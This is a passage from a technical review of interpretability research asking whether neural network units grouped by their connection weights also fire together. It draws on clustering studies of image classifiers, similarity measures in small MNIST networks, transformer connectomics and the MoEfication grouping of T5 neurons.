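Strong chance correlations also come in groups. If one weight correlates at 0.9 with each of two others, those two must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more. With 20 copies, each weight corresponds to a direction in a 19-dimensional space, and 10,240 directions cannot all be far apart in so few dimensions. The clustering algorithm puts weights with similar directions side by side, so faint blocks can appear in pure noise. Adding copies makes these blocks fade, as happened on CIFAR-10.

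Chance is a worse explanation for the MNIST blocks, because they persisted when the number of copies rose from 50 to 200, which halves the typical chance correlation. A firmer test would be to shuffle each weight's values among the copies, separately for every weight, and cluster again. Any blocks that remained would be due to chance. Meurs doesn't report such a control.

### The missing experiment

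Testing whether correlated weights go with joint activation would first require copies whose units correspond. One way to get such copies is to start them all from the same weights. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights keep the correspondence between their hidden units. For copies that start from different weights, *Model Merging* (2026) describes matching units either by how similarly they respond to data or by their weights alone. Matching by weights suits this question better because it keeps activation data out of the blocks of correlated weights.

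*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a procedure for matching units across copies of networks with one hidden layer, including some with 1,024 hidden units. It combines each unit's incoming and outgoing weights into one list. An algorithm reorders the units of every copy to bring these lists as close as possible to the average over all copies, then recomputes the average and repeats. In deeper networks, the order chosen for one layer affects the match in the next. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) includes a small example in which a greedy method, working in one direction only, matches two networks so badly that their average doesn't compute what either of them did.

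With matched copies, a researcher could leave one out and compute the blocks from the rest. Blocks contain weights rather than units, so each hidden unit would go to the block that holds most of its ten outgoing weights. The researcher would then run the left-out copy on the 10,000 MNIST test images, record which hidden units fire on each, and compute φ for every pair of units, excluding those that always or never fire. If the blocks reflect joint activation, the average φ should be higher within blocks than between them, and the difference should be larger than for random groups of the same sizes. Averaging the activations for each digit could then show which digits each block responds to.

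This test would be worth running with and without DropConnect, because randomly removing weights during training may make units redundant, as dropout can, and so change which ones fire together. Repeating the test on unmatched copies would check the procedure itself, because the expected difference between pairs within blocks and pairs across blocks is then zero, however strongly the units in each copy work together.

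## Clusters from weights and from activations in image classifiers

An algorithm can group units by their weights using only one trained network. It looks for groups of units that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers with *spectral clustering*, a standard method for dividing a graph into parts.

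### Spectral clustering step by step

The first step is to turn the network into a graph in which each unit is a node. Two units in neighbouring layers share an edge, whose weight is the absolute value of the connection weight between them. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels, and the edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values in the grid of weights that links the two channels. The graph leaves out the biases.

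The next step is to define a good division. For a group of nodes X, let W(X, rest) be the total weight of the edges that leave the group, and let vol(X) be the sum of the edge weights at each of its nodes. The *normalized cut* of a division into k groups is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ).

Dividing the n-cut by k gives roughly the share of edge weight that leaves the groups.

For example, suppose pixels P and Q feed hidden units 1 and 2. The weights from P to unit 1 and from Q to unit 2 are both 3, and the other two weights are −1. The absolute values of the weights at each node add up to 4, so any pair of nodes has a volume of 8. Grouping P with unit 1 and Q with unit 2 cuts the two edges of absolute weight 1, which gives an n-cut of 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. Grouping P with unit 2 and Q with unit 1 cuts the two edges of weight 3, which gives an n-cut of 6/8 + 6/8 = 1.5.

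A real network has far too many possible divisions to check, so spectral clustering solves an easier problem. It gives each node i a number yᵢ and tries to make

Σ Aᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

small, where the sum runs over all edges and Aᵢⱼ is the edge weight. Nodes with a heavy edge between them then get similar numbers. The solutions are the eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where D is a diagonal matrix holding each node's total edge weight. The first eigenvector gives every node the same number, which is no help. In the example, the second gives +1 to P and unit 1 and −1 to Q and unit 2, which is the better division. To find k groups, as *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the first version of the same work, explains, the algorithm takes the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each node then has k coordinates, and a simpler algorithm called k-means groups nodes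 whose coordinates are close together.

Units in the same layer of this graph have no edges between them, so they end up in the same cluster only if they have strong connections to the same units in other layers. Taking the absolute value of each weight removes its sign, so two hidden units with exactly opposite incoming weights have the same incoming edges, even if they are never active together.

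### How clusterable trained networks are

Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 clusters. To check whether a low n-cut came only from the mix of large and small weights, they shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered again, usually 50 times. Their basic networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

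All ten of these networks trained without regularization (extra pressure towards small weights or robust units) had a lower n-cut than all 50 of their shuffled versions, as did all ten trained with dropout. But the differences were modest. In digit networks trained with dropout and pruning, which removed 90% of the weights, about 70% of the edge weight left the clusters, compared with 77% after shuffling. Without dropout or pruning, the figures were 84% and 85%.

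Small convolutional networks were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. VGG, a larger convolutional network, was reliably more clusterable when trained on CIFAR-10 only with both dropout and pruning. Six published convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions, again often by a small margin.

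The clusters seem to come from learning rather than from the training procedure alone. Networks trained on random images and labels that they couldn't memorize were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions, but all ten networks that memorized a smaller random set were more clusterable than theirs. Still, Filan (2024) says in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that the clusterability results alone don't demonstrate any functional relevance.

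### The same algorithm applied to activity

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) studied function by running the same clustering algorithm on two graphs. The first used absolute connection weights, as before. For the second, they computed Spearman's correlation (Pearson's correlation applied to ranks) between the activity of each pair of units over a set of validation images, then squared it to get the edge weight. They measured activity before the ReLU because they thought that how far a sum falls below zero also carries information.

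Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so these activation clusters can also contain units that alternate rather than fire together. *Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) instead uses the cosine between two units' activations to build a graph for deciding what to prune. For ReLU outputs, that cosine is zero if the units are never active together.

Hod and colleagues tested six kinds of network:

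- perceptrons (fully connected networks) with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST
- convolutional networks with three layers of 64 channels, also trained on MNIST
- VGG networks with 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10
- published VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet.

They trained five copies of each of the smaller designs, and used 16 clusters for these and 32 for the ImageNet networks. They clustered either the whole network at once or each layer separately, using only its connections or correlations with the neighbouring layers. When a cluster spanned several layers, they split it by layer. They then compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer, on four measures:

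- *Accuracy drop* is how much accuracy the network loses when all weights into and out of the group are set to zero. It measures how important the group is.
- *Class range* is the difference between the largest and smallest accuracy drop for any single class. A large range means that the group matters more for some classes than for others.
- *Visualization score* is how strongly a single image, optimized for the purpose, can drive the whole group. It adds up the absolute values of the units' activity before the ReLU.
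- *Output entropy* is how undecided the network is about the label of that optimized image. Low entropy suggests that the group is tied to a particular class.

The last three are meant to measure coherence, or whether the units in a group respond to related things.

### Reading the Fisher statistic

Each group has a rank among 20, itself and its 19 random controls. Hod and colleagues convert the ranks to percentiles p, from 0.025 for the best to 0.975 for the worst, and average them over a network's n groups as

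F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ.

If the clusters are no better than random groups, all 20 ranks are equally likely and F averages 0.98. If every cluster beats all its controls, F is 3.69.

The logarithm gives the best ranks much more influence than the worst. If half the clusters came first and half came last, F would be 1.86, even though their average rank would be no better than chance. A high F therefore shows that unusually many clusters score well, but the typical cluster may not. A second figure, the *effect measure*, describes the typical cluster. It averages 2x/(x + μ) over the clusters, where x is the cluster's score and μ is the mean score of its controls, so 1 means no difference from random groups.

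The table gives F for the two measures on which clusters did best.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy drop** | | | | |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 2.05 | 1.46 | 1.69 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.40 | 1.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 2.15 | 1.89 | 1.66 |
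| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.31 |
| **Visualization score** | | | | |
| Perceptron, MNIST | 1.32 | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.36 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.67 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.85 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 | 2.23 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

F was significantly above 0.98 in 19 of the 20 tests of accuracy drop and 15 of the 20 tests of visualization score. So clusters found without running the network on any data contained more important and more coherent groups than chance would produce.

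The typical cluster's accuracy drop was clearly larger than that of random groups in only 5 of the 20 tests, four of them on VGG-16. For whole-network weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG, F was 1.50 but the effect measure was 0.68, which corresponds to a cluster about half as important as its controls.

One possible reason is that the controls match each cluster's layer and number of units but not the magnitude of its weights. The n-cut depends on a group's total edge weight, so one cluster may have a few units with large weights and another may have many units with small weights. If larger weights go with greater importance, the first kind of cluster would be more important than its controls and the second kind less important, which would raise F without raising the average.

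How strongly large weights correlate with importance depends on the network. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) found almost no correlation in an unregularized perceptron with just enough neurons for its task, about 50. The correlation rose as the network grew, and was high at every size under L1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of weights. Controls matched on total weight would show how much of the accuracy result is explained by weight size.

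Duplicate neurons are another possible explanation, since either method is likely to put neurons with similar weights and similar activity in the same cluster. Hod and colleagues reply that activation clusters, which pick up duplicates more easily, should then score higher, but don't reliably do so. They also trained VGGs without regularization, which should contain fewer duplicates. However, they report identical figures for those networks in the accuracy tests and the visualization tests, so at least one set must be a mistake, and the comparison can't show whether duplicates are the explanation.

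### Few clusters belong to a class

Few tests of the class-specific measures were significant (2 of 20 for class range and 4 of 20 for output entropy). In VGG-16, F for class range was between 0.49 and 0.70, so removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group did.

Both significant results for class range came from weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 VGG, where F was 2.12 for the whole network and 1.27 by layer. For activation clusters in the same networks, F was 0.97 and 1.03. The effect measures for the weight clusters were 0.41 and 0.69, so a minority of these clusters were strongly tied to particular classes, but the typical cluster was less strongly tied to them than a random group was.

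Filan points out that this fits poorly with the standard view that neurons learn features people would recognize, because some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a similar gap in networks trained to have clustered weights. Another possible explanation is that units are the wrong thing to group. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that single units respond to mixtures of features in most transformers and in networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, and it looks for modules beyond single neurons. This explanation is less secure for the ReLU classifiers here.

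### Similar scores do not mean the same groups

Neither weight clusters nor activation clusters are better overall, but the differences in individual networks are large and go in both directions. Weight clusters did better on accuracy drop in the MNIST perceptron (2.13 against 1.46 for the whole network), and activation clusters did much better on visualization score in the CIFAR-10 VGG. Hod and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all their clustering methods give similar results, which surprised them because the weight graph contains no information from running the network.

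The VGG difference appeared with 8, 12 and 16 clusters. Across these counts, F for the visualization score ranged from 2.34 to 2.73 for activation clusters and from 0.83 to 1.87 for weight clusters. With 16 clusters, a single image could drive the typical activation cluster about twice as strongly as a random group, but it drove weight clusters no more strongly than random groups, or slightly less. Activation clusters have an advantage on this measure because both the clusters and the score use activity before the ReLU and ignore its sign. A single image can easily drive units whose pre-ReLU sums rise and fall together or in opposition.

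Even equal scores wouldn't show that the two methods had grouped the same units, because Hod and colleagues compared each method's clusters only with random groups. Suppose a layer has 16 units, one to detect each of four kinds of stroke in each of four corners of the image. One method groups the units by corner and the other by stroke. Removing any of these groups could hurt accuracy more than removing four random units, because the network would lose all its information about one corner or one kind of stroke, so both methods would get high scores. Yet units that share a corner detect different strokes, so no two units would be grouped together by both methods.

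A direct test would count how often two units in the same weight cluster are also in the same activation cluster, and compare that with the rate for random clusters of the same sizes. The paper, its appendix and Filan's later account of the same experiments don't include such a test, though a comparison of this kind exists for 249 small networks.

The best sign that the two methods agree is an illustration in the appendix. Hod and colleagues trained perceptrons on images with two digits side by side, where the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. Almost all the first-layer clusters, whether they came from weights or activations, responded mainly to one half of the image. So both methods seem to have found the same broad division in a task that was designed to have one. But the units in a cluster don't necessarily fire together, because two units that respond mainly to the left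 half may be activated by different digits.

### Connection weights and firing between layers

Comparing individual connections with measured activity avoids the need to choose clusters. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) does this in a spiking network, whose units either send a spike or stay silent at each time step. The network is a version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The researchers ran it on 10,000 test images for four time steps each, recording 40,000 steps for each of roughly 8,000 neurons per layer. They then measured how often spikes coincided in pairs of neurons from neighbouring layers, using a coefficient that, like φ, is zero when spikes coincide as often as expected by chance.

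In all three plotted pairs of layers, larger connection weights tended to go with more coincident firing. The relation was weaker among pairs of units with significantly positive coincidence, so strong coincidence was not confined to large weights. Part of that weakening is expected, because selecting pairs by their coincidence narrows the range of coincidence values, which usually lowers a correlation.

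Many pairs of neurons with no direct connection also fired together more than chance predicts. Directly connected pairs accounted for more of the joint firing in the early and middle layers, but by the last pair of layers connected and unconnected pairs contributed about equally. Unconnected neurons can fire together because they are linked through longer paths or driven by the same parts of the image. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that clusters of connections lead to clusters of function only if paths of several steps also stay inside the clusters.

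To test how much joint firing can arise without learned connections, the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. The distribution of coincidence and the share of significant pairs hardly changed in the early and middle layers. However, a neuron's response was no longer regularly related to the joint firing of its partners, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent groups. Shuffling also silenced most neurons, so the comparison covers only those that stayed active. Still, a significant correlation between neurons in two layers is weak evidence that training connected them.

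Weights may predict the effect of an intervention better than they predict which units are ordinarily active together. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured how strongly later parts of several language models depended on the output of an earlier component, partly by removing or reversing that output. It compared the size of this dependence with an alignment score computed from weights alone. The score is the cosine between what the earlier component writes and what the later part reads, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82 in every model. But the score has no sign, so it can indicate a strong link between two parts but not whether activity in the first raises or lowers activity in the second.

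## Eight similarity measures compared in 249 small networks

Hod and colleagues did not check whether their weight clusters and activation clusters contained the same units. Lange and colleagues checked whether eight definitions of similarity grouped the same units together. Four of the definitions are *input-side*, comparing how the network's inputs drive two units, and four are *output-side*, comparing how the two units affect the network's output. The researchers expected all eight to give consistent clusters, but the input-side and output-side definitions mostly grouped different units together.

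### Four measures, each in two versions

Every measure scores the similarity between two units, i and j, in the same hidden layer, using K test images. In the formulas, hᵢ is the activity of unit i on an image, h̄ᵢ is its mean over the K images, and Σₖ sums over the images.

*Activation covariance* is high if the two activities rise and fall together, or in opposition:

cov(i, j) = |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1).

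*Input sensitivity* uses the gradient ∇hᵢ, which lists how fast unit i's activity changes as each pixel changes. The score is high if the same changes to the pixels affect both units:

in(i, j) = |Σₖ ∇hᵢ · ∇hⱼ| / K.

*Output sensitivity* is high if changes to the two units have similar effects on y, the list of the network's ten class scores:

out(i, j) = |Σₖ (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ)| / K.

The *loss Hessian* uses the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces. It is high if changing one unit's activity alters how much the other unit's activity matters to the loss:

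loss(i, j) = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K.

Each measure also has a normalised version, which divides the score by the square root of the product of the two units' scores with themselves. This stops a few highly variable units from dominating the result. Normalising the covariance gives the absolute value of Pearson's correlation.

### Weight similarity times joint firing

In the first hidden layer, input sensitivity combines weight similarity and co-activation in one number. While a ReLU unit is active, its gradient with respect to the pixels is simply its incoming weight vector wᵢ. While it is inactive, the gradient is zero. So ∇hᵢ · ∇hⱼ equals wᵢ · wⱼ on images where both units fire and zero on all others. Since wᵢ · wⱼ is the same for every image, the average is

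in(i, j) = |wᵢ · wⱼ| × pᵢⱼ,

where pᵢⱼ is the joint firing rate. A unit's score with itself is ‖wᵢ‖² pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of images on which it fires. The normalised score is therefore

|cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)| × pᵢⱼ / √(pᵢ pⱼ).

The second factor is the geometric mean of the rate at which j fires when i does and the rate at which i fires when j does.

The table compares a unit that has weights (2, 1, 0) with five possible partners. Every unit fires on half of the images.

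| Partner's weights | Cosine | Both fire | Input sensitivity | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (0, 1, 2) | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A high normalised score requires both similar (or opposite) weights and frequent joint firing, but a low score doesn't show which is missing. The second and third partners have equal scores, although the second has similar weights and seldom fires with the unit, while the third has dissimilar weights and often fires with it. The fourth scores zero even though it fires on exactly the same images as the unit.

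The formula doesn't carry over to the second hidden layer, where a unit's gradient also depends on which first-layer units are active. But output sensitivity becomes simple there. The class scores are a weighted sum of the second layer's activities, so ∂y/∂hᵢ is just the unit's list of ten outgoing weights, vᵢ, and

out(i, j) = |vᵢ · vⱼ|.

This score doesn't depend on the images, and its normalised version is the absolute cosine of the outgoing weights. Comparing output-sensitivity clusters with covariance clusters in this layer therefore directly tests whether units with similar outgoing weights are active together.

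### The modularity score Q

To find clusters, Lange and colleagues look for the division of a layer that maximises the *modularity score* Q, a standard measure in network science. They leave out each unit's similarity to itself and divide the remaining scores by their total, so that they add up to 1. Then

Q = Σ (e − a²),

where the sum runs over clusters. For each cluster, e is the share of all similarity that lies between its own members, and a is the share that its members have with any unit, inside or outside the cluster. The term a² is the value of e to expect if similarity depended only on each unit's total.

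Suppose a layer has four units. Units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.8, as do units 3 and 4, and the other four pairs have 0.1 each. The similarities add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 is within the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4}, so the values of e add up to 0.8. Each cluster has half of the total similarity, so Q = 0.8 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.3. Putting all four units in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. If the similar pairs rise to 0.9 and the others fall to 0.05, Q for the two clusters rises to 0.4. Q can therefore rise because units become more similar within clusters and less similar between them, even if the clusters contain the same units.

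This method doesn't need the number of clusters chosen in advance, unlike the spectral clustering of connection graphs. Finding the best division exactly is impractical, so the researchers approximate it in two steps. First, they split the layer in two using the signs of an eigenvector, keep the split if it raises Q, and try to split each part again. Then they repeatedly pick a unit at random and reassign it, favouring clusters that give a high Q but sometimes accepting a slightly lower Q to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum.

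*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that very different divisions of a graph of attention heads in the language model GPT-2 can have nearly the same Q. Ten runs of another search algorithm gave values of Q between 0.264 and 0.285, but the agreement between the first division and the others was as low as 0.67, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. So two similarity measures could produce different clusters even if each measure's clusters suited the other measure almost as well as that measure's own clusters did.

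### Two families of clusters

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They trained nine networks at each of 30 regularization settings, which comprised nine strengths of L2 penalty (on squared weights), seven strengths of L1 penalty (on absolute weights) and 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%. They discarded 21 networks with less than 80% test accuracy, leaving 249. All the discarded networks had extreme settings. They also analysed 500 untrained networks for reference.

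Lange and colleagues compared the clusters from all eight measures for each layer of each network. On average, the input-side measures gave similar clusters to one another, as did the output-side measures, but the two families agreed little with each other. Normalising made little difference. To check whether the families disagreed only because several divisions were equally good, they also took the best clusters for one measure and calculated their Q under another, and found the same overall pattern.

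The averages cover both layers, so they don't separately show how well outgoing weights agree with activation covariance in the second layer. But such a low average would be unlikely if the two agreed strongly there.

The input-side measures agreed weakly at low levels of all three kinds of regularization, but very strongly as regularization increased. This matters for the first layer, where input sensitivity is partly a measure of weights by its formula. In lightly regularized networks, multiplying joint firing by weight similarity seems to have changed the clusters considerably. Even where the measures agreed, the agreement doesn't show that weights alone would have given the same clusters, because input sensitivity also includes the joint firing rate. Clustering by the cosine alone would test that.

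The untrained networks help to separate what training does from what the measures have in common. Much of the agreement among output-side measures was already present before training, while agreement among input-side measures appeared only with training. The formulas suggest why. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss Hessian in the second layer is

loss(i, j) = |vᵢᵀ M vⱼ|,

where M depends only on the probabilities that the network gives to the ten classes. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The score is then about a tenth of the absolute dot product of the outgoing weights, after subtracting each vector's mean, so it is nearly the same measure as output sensitivity.

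Random vectors of 784 input weights typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, so chance largely determines the weight factor in the first layer. Activations can still correlate strongly because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

### Dropout makes near-copies

Dropout raised Q more than either weight penalty did, especially for input-side measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would lower Q by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, so the increase came from sharper contrast between clusters. The researchers conclude that dropout makes the units within a cluster behave like near-copies, perhaps so that when training removes one, another can supply the same information. They note that this has little to do with what people usually mean by a module. A high Q may mean that a layer contains many duplicates rather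 than parts with different jobs.

Other work supports this explanation. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) found that dropout increased redundant information in the hidden layers of networks trained on logic gates. *Implicit regularization of dropout* (2022) describes the same effect in weights. In a small network trained to imitate a single neuron, the hidden units' weight vectors pointed in only two directions with dropout, but not without it.

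Joint activity is easiest to infer from weights when units are near-copies of each other, because weight similarity, covariance and input sensitivity all group such units together. Nearly half of the 30 settings used dropout, so the average agreement among input-side measures may be higher than in networks with fewer near-copies.

The effect also depends on network size. Lange and colleagues repeated the experiment with two layers of 256 units and with five layers of 64. Dropout still raised Q in the wider networks, but its advantage over the weight penalties was much smaller. In the deeper networks, its advantage was even larger for input-side measures. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a related pattern. In networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, dropout cut the number of features by up to half, and the losses were sharpest in narrow networks. The paper proposes that redundant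 copies leave less room for other features.

### Evidence from larger networks

The MNIST results show that input-side and output-side clusters needn't match, even in a network that does its task well. The same split between families appeared in the wider and deeper versions. But the amount of agreement may be specific to networks this small. With only ten outputs, at most ten of the 64 units in the last hidden layer can have mutually perpendicular outgoing weights, so many units must resemble each other on the output side. Lange and colleagues also say it isn't obvious that recognizing digits has a modular solution, and that the two families might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

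In language models, the inputs that activate a feature often differ from the outputs it promotes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 learned features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's outgoing weights favour most. They gave a feature a high input score if it fired on those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it made the model more likely to produce them. Few features scored high on both. One feature fired on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". The scores are for single features, so they are a reason to expect different clusters but not a test of whether they occur.

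Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, grouped neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly ranked among the top five in their layers on the same prompts. They counted a prompt as explained if removing a group changed the model's prediction and keeping the group but little else in the same layers preserved it. When they ranked neurons by activation times the gradient of the predicted token's log-probability, up to 10,000 groups explained 9.94% of prompts. When they ranked them by activation alone, the groups explained 2.5–2.7%, no better than the 2.91% for shuffled groups.

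So in this model, being highly active together was a poor guide to which neurons jointly support a prediction. The comparison favours the gradient somewhat, because the gradient and the test both measure effects on the output. Ranking neurons by the size of their activation is also cruder than correlating their activity.

Weights and activity can be compared more directly in attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, measured a head's activity by the length of its output vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads are arranged in groups of four that share some incoming weights by design. Within a layer, heads in the same group had more strongly correlated activity than heads in different groups, with average absolute correlations of 0.36 and 0.18.

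Connection weights were a much weaker guide. Across pairs of heads in different layers, connection strength had a correlation of only 0.075 with how closely the heads' activity was related. The correlation was 0.17 in the first third of the model and 0.01 in the last. In GPT-2 Small, it was close to zero overall (−0.03) but 0.20 in both the middle and last thirds, so a figure for a whole model can hide a relation within parts of it.

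Clusters based on activity can also be informative in untrained networks. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) clustered the individual numbers in language models' hidden states by their correlations and measured how much these clusters explained about each layer's response to small changes in its input. The clusters explained more than random groups of the same sizes, but the advantage was largest in an untrained version of OLMo 3 7B, where it appeared in all 32 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts therefore recommend comparing activation clusters with those of an untrained network before attributing them to learning.

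## Grouping the neurons of T5 by weights or by joint firing

If the neurons in a group fire together, a computer can save time by skipping the whole group on inputs that leave it inactive. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to speed up T5, a family of language models from Google. Their method, MoEfication, divides the neurons of a layer into groups and runs only some of the groups on each input. They grouped the neurons by weights in one version and by measured joint firing in another, and the two versions were about equally accurate. However, random groups did almost as well when an ideal selector chose which ones to run, so accuracy is a poor test of whether the neurons in a group fire together.

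### The layer and its sparse firing

T5 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its attention layers move information between positions in a text, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. A feed-forward layer takes the hidden state x at one position and computes

h = xW₁ + b₁

F(x) = ReLU(h)W₂ + b₂.

Column n of W₁ holds the incoming weights of neuron n, and row n of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. When hₙ is negative, the neuron adds nothing to the output and can be skipped.

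On the three tasks described below, an average input to T5-Large activates only 2.0–2.5% of the neurons, or about 80 to 100 of the 4,096 in a layer. Larger versions of T5 activate a smaller share of their neurons. Before fine-tuning, the average is 4.2% in the smallest version (60 million parameters) and 1.5% in the largest (3 billion).

Finding exactly which neurons fire requires calculating all of h, which is half of the layer's computation. Zhang and colleagues therefore divide each layer of T5-Large into 128 groups of 32 neurons, and a small selector predicts which groups an input needs. The method's name refers to mixture-of-experts models, which have such groups from the start of training. *EMO* (2026) reports that in standard versions of these models, the groups specialise in particular words rather than topics.

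### Two ways to form the groups

The first method uses only W₁, applying balanced k-means to the neurons' incoming weight vectors. Ordinary k-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The balanced version forces all groups to be the same size, so a neuron may be grouped with others that don't resemble it much. Zhang and colleagues justify the method by the intuition that neurons with similar vectors will fire at the same time. This intuition can fail if the neurons' biases differ or if some directions in the input vary much more than others.

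The second method runs the model on training examples and builds a graph with an edge between each pair of neurons. The weight of the edge between neurons n and m is

co-activation(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x) · 1[hₙ(x) > 0 and hₘ(x) > 0],

where the last factor is 1 if both neurons fire on input x and 0 otherwise. A partitioning algorithm then looks for equal groups with as little edge weight as possible between them. It merges strongly linked neurons into larger nodes, repeatedly splits the resulting graph in two, and finally swaps neurons between groups to improve the split.

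This formula adds up products of activity, so it isn't a joint firing rate. In the invented table of activations near the start, each pair of units from A, B and C has the same joint firing rate, but the scores are 9 for A and B, 13 for B and C, and 33 for A and C. The formula also doesn't correct for chance, so a neuron that fires often and strongly has heavy edges to many others, even if it fires independently of them.

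### Accuracy with a fifth of the neurons

Zhang and colleagues compared the groups on SST-2 (deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive), MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and RACE (multiple-choice questions about a text). Guessing would score about 50%, 33% and 25%. The model ran 20% of the neurons in each layer, or about 26 groups. As a baseline, the researchers also split each layer's neurons in the order the model stores them, which is effectively random because hidden units have no meaningful order.

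They chose the groups to run in several ways, three of which appear in the table:

- *Ideal selection* calculates all of h and picks the groups with the most total activity. It saves little time but shows how well a set of groups could do.
- *Trained selection* uses a small network that predicts each group's total activity from x.
- *One-neuron selection* picks one neuron at random to represent each group and scores the group by the cosine between x and that neuron's incoming weights. Zhang and colleagues call this "random selection", although it doesn't pick the groups themselves at random.

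| Groups | Selection | SST-2 | MNLI | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | None | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random | Ideal | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Weights | Ideal | 95.5 | 88.8 | 80.9 |
| Co-activation | Ideal | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random | Trained | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Weights | Trained | 95.9 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Co-activation | Trained | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |
| Random | One neuron | 65.9 | 36.3 | 29.2 |
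| Weights | One neuron | 70.6 | 36.4 | 41.8 |
| Co-activation | One neuron | 85.3 | 68.5 | 54.7 |

With the trained selector, weight groups and co-activation groups score within half a point of each other on every task. Zhang and colleagues call co-activation the best method overall, but Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) write in *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* that MoEfication's weight-based method performed better. The trained selector's results don't clearly support either view.

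### Why random groups do so well

With ideal selection, random groups lower the model's accuracy by at most 2.2 points. The loss is small mainly because the 26 selected groups hold about 820 neurons, while only about 100 neurons fire on a given input. Even if each neuron fired on 2.5% of inputs, independently of the others, the 20% of groups with the most firing neurons would contain about 56% of all the firing neurons. Ideal selection also favours the groups with the most activity, so the neurons it misses tend to be the weaker ones.

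Perfect groups would cover all the firing neurons instead of 56%, but random groups already lose so little accuracy that better groups could hardly improve on it. A smaller budget would show the difference more clearly. If the model ran only 5% of the groups, random groups would cover about 19% of the firing neurons under the same assumptions, while perfect groups could still cover all of them.

The methods differ a little more with the trained selector. Weight groups beat random groups by 1.8, 3.4 and 3.7 points on the three tasks, probably because the total activity of a weight group is easier to predict. This would fit with neurons with similar weights tending to fire together, but the comparison doesn't measure joint firing.

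The differences are largest with one-neuron selection, where a single neuron has to represent 31 others. On MNLI, weight groups score no better than random groups and barely better than guessing, while co-activation groups score 68.5. The neurons in a weight group may hardly ever fire together, but these scores alone don't establish that.

However, co-activation groups may have another advantage. The formula favours neurons that are often active, so the partition may put many of them in the same few groups. A crude selector that chose those groups for almost every input could then do fairly well, even if the other groups were no better than random. Zhang and colleagues found such an imbalance in T5-Small, where the selector chose some groups for more than 80% of inputs and others for fewer than 10%.

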